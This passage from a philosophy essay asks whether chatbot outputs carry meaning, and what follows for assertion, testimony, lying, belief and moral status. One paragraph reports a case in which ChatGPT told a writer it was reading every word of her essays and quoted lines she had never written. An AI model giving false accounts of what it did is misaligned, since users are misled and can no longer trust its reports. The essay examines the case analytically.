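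One could reject all of this and still accept his conclusion about responsibility. Blame makes little sense unless someone can stand by what they said or take it back. Whether a chatbot could ever do this depends on how it keeps and uses its earlier statements, and we can't determine that from Searle's distinction.

### What a verdict would settle

If the outputs are meaningful, the chatbot's sentence expresses the true proposition that Peano was a mathematician. It doesn't follow that the chatbot has *asserted* anything. When Luke makes an assertion, he vouches for it, and we can ask him how he knows. Stone and Stojnić treat it as a separate question whether a chatbot itself says or means what its sentences mean.

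Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that if a chatbot's outputs aren't assertions, they aren't testimony, so we can't learn from a chatbot the way we learn from a witness. We might still learn from it as we learn from a thermometer, provided it is reliable enough.

Lying requires more than writing something false. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose among her essays. When she asked whether it was really reading them, it answered that it was reading "every word", and quoted lines she had never written. Stone and Stojnić say it had not retrieved the texts. If its words had their ordinary meaning, the answer was false. To call it a lie, we would also need to know that the system took it to be false and gave it anyway. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view, the answer wasn't false, though the meaning Guinzburg naturally gave it misled her.

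AI researchers often set a lower standard for honesty, that a model shouldn't make things up or mislead people. Stone and Stojnić observe that even this standard assumes outputs can be true or false.

Beliefs and meaningful words can each exist without the other. A parrot that had picked up "Peano was a mathematician" from its owner might, on some of these accounts, produce a meaningful sentence without believing anything about Peano. A wolf has no words, but on most modern views it can believe that there is a deer behind the trees. So a model might have beliefs even if its outputs were meaningless. Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow that it could have beliefs, but think they would be about tokens.

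Moral status is even less closely tied to meaning. Freire and colleagues distinguish three questions: whether a system can make good moral judgments, whether it can be responsible for what it does, and whether anyone can wrong it. A diary can contain meaningful sentences about pain, but it can't be hurt. If a chatbot writes "I am in pain" and the words have their ordinary meaning, the sentence is true or false, and we would have to examine the system to find out which. If the words mean nothing, they aren't evidence that the system is in pain. They aren't evidence against it either, since infants feel pain long before they can say so.
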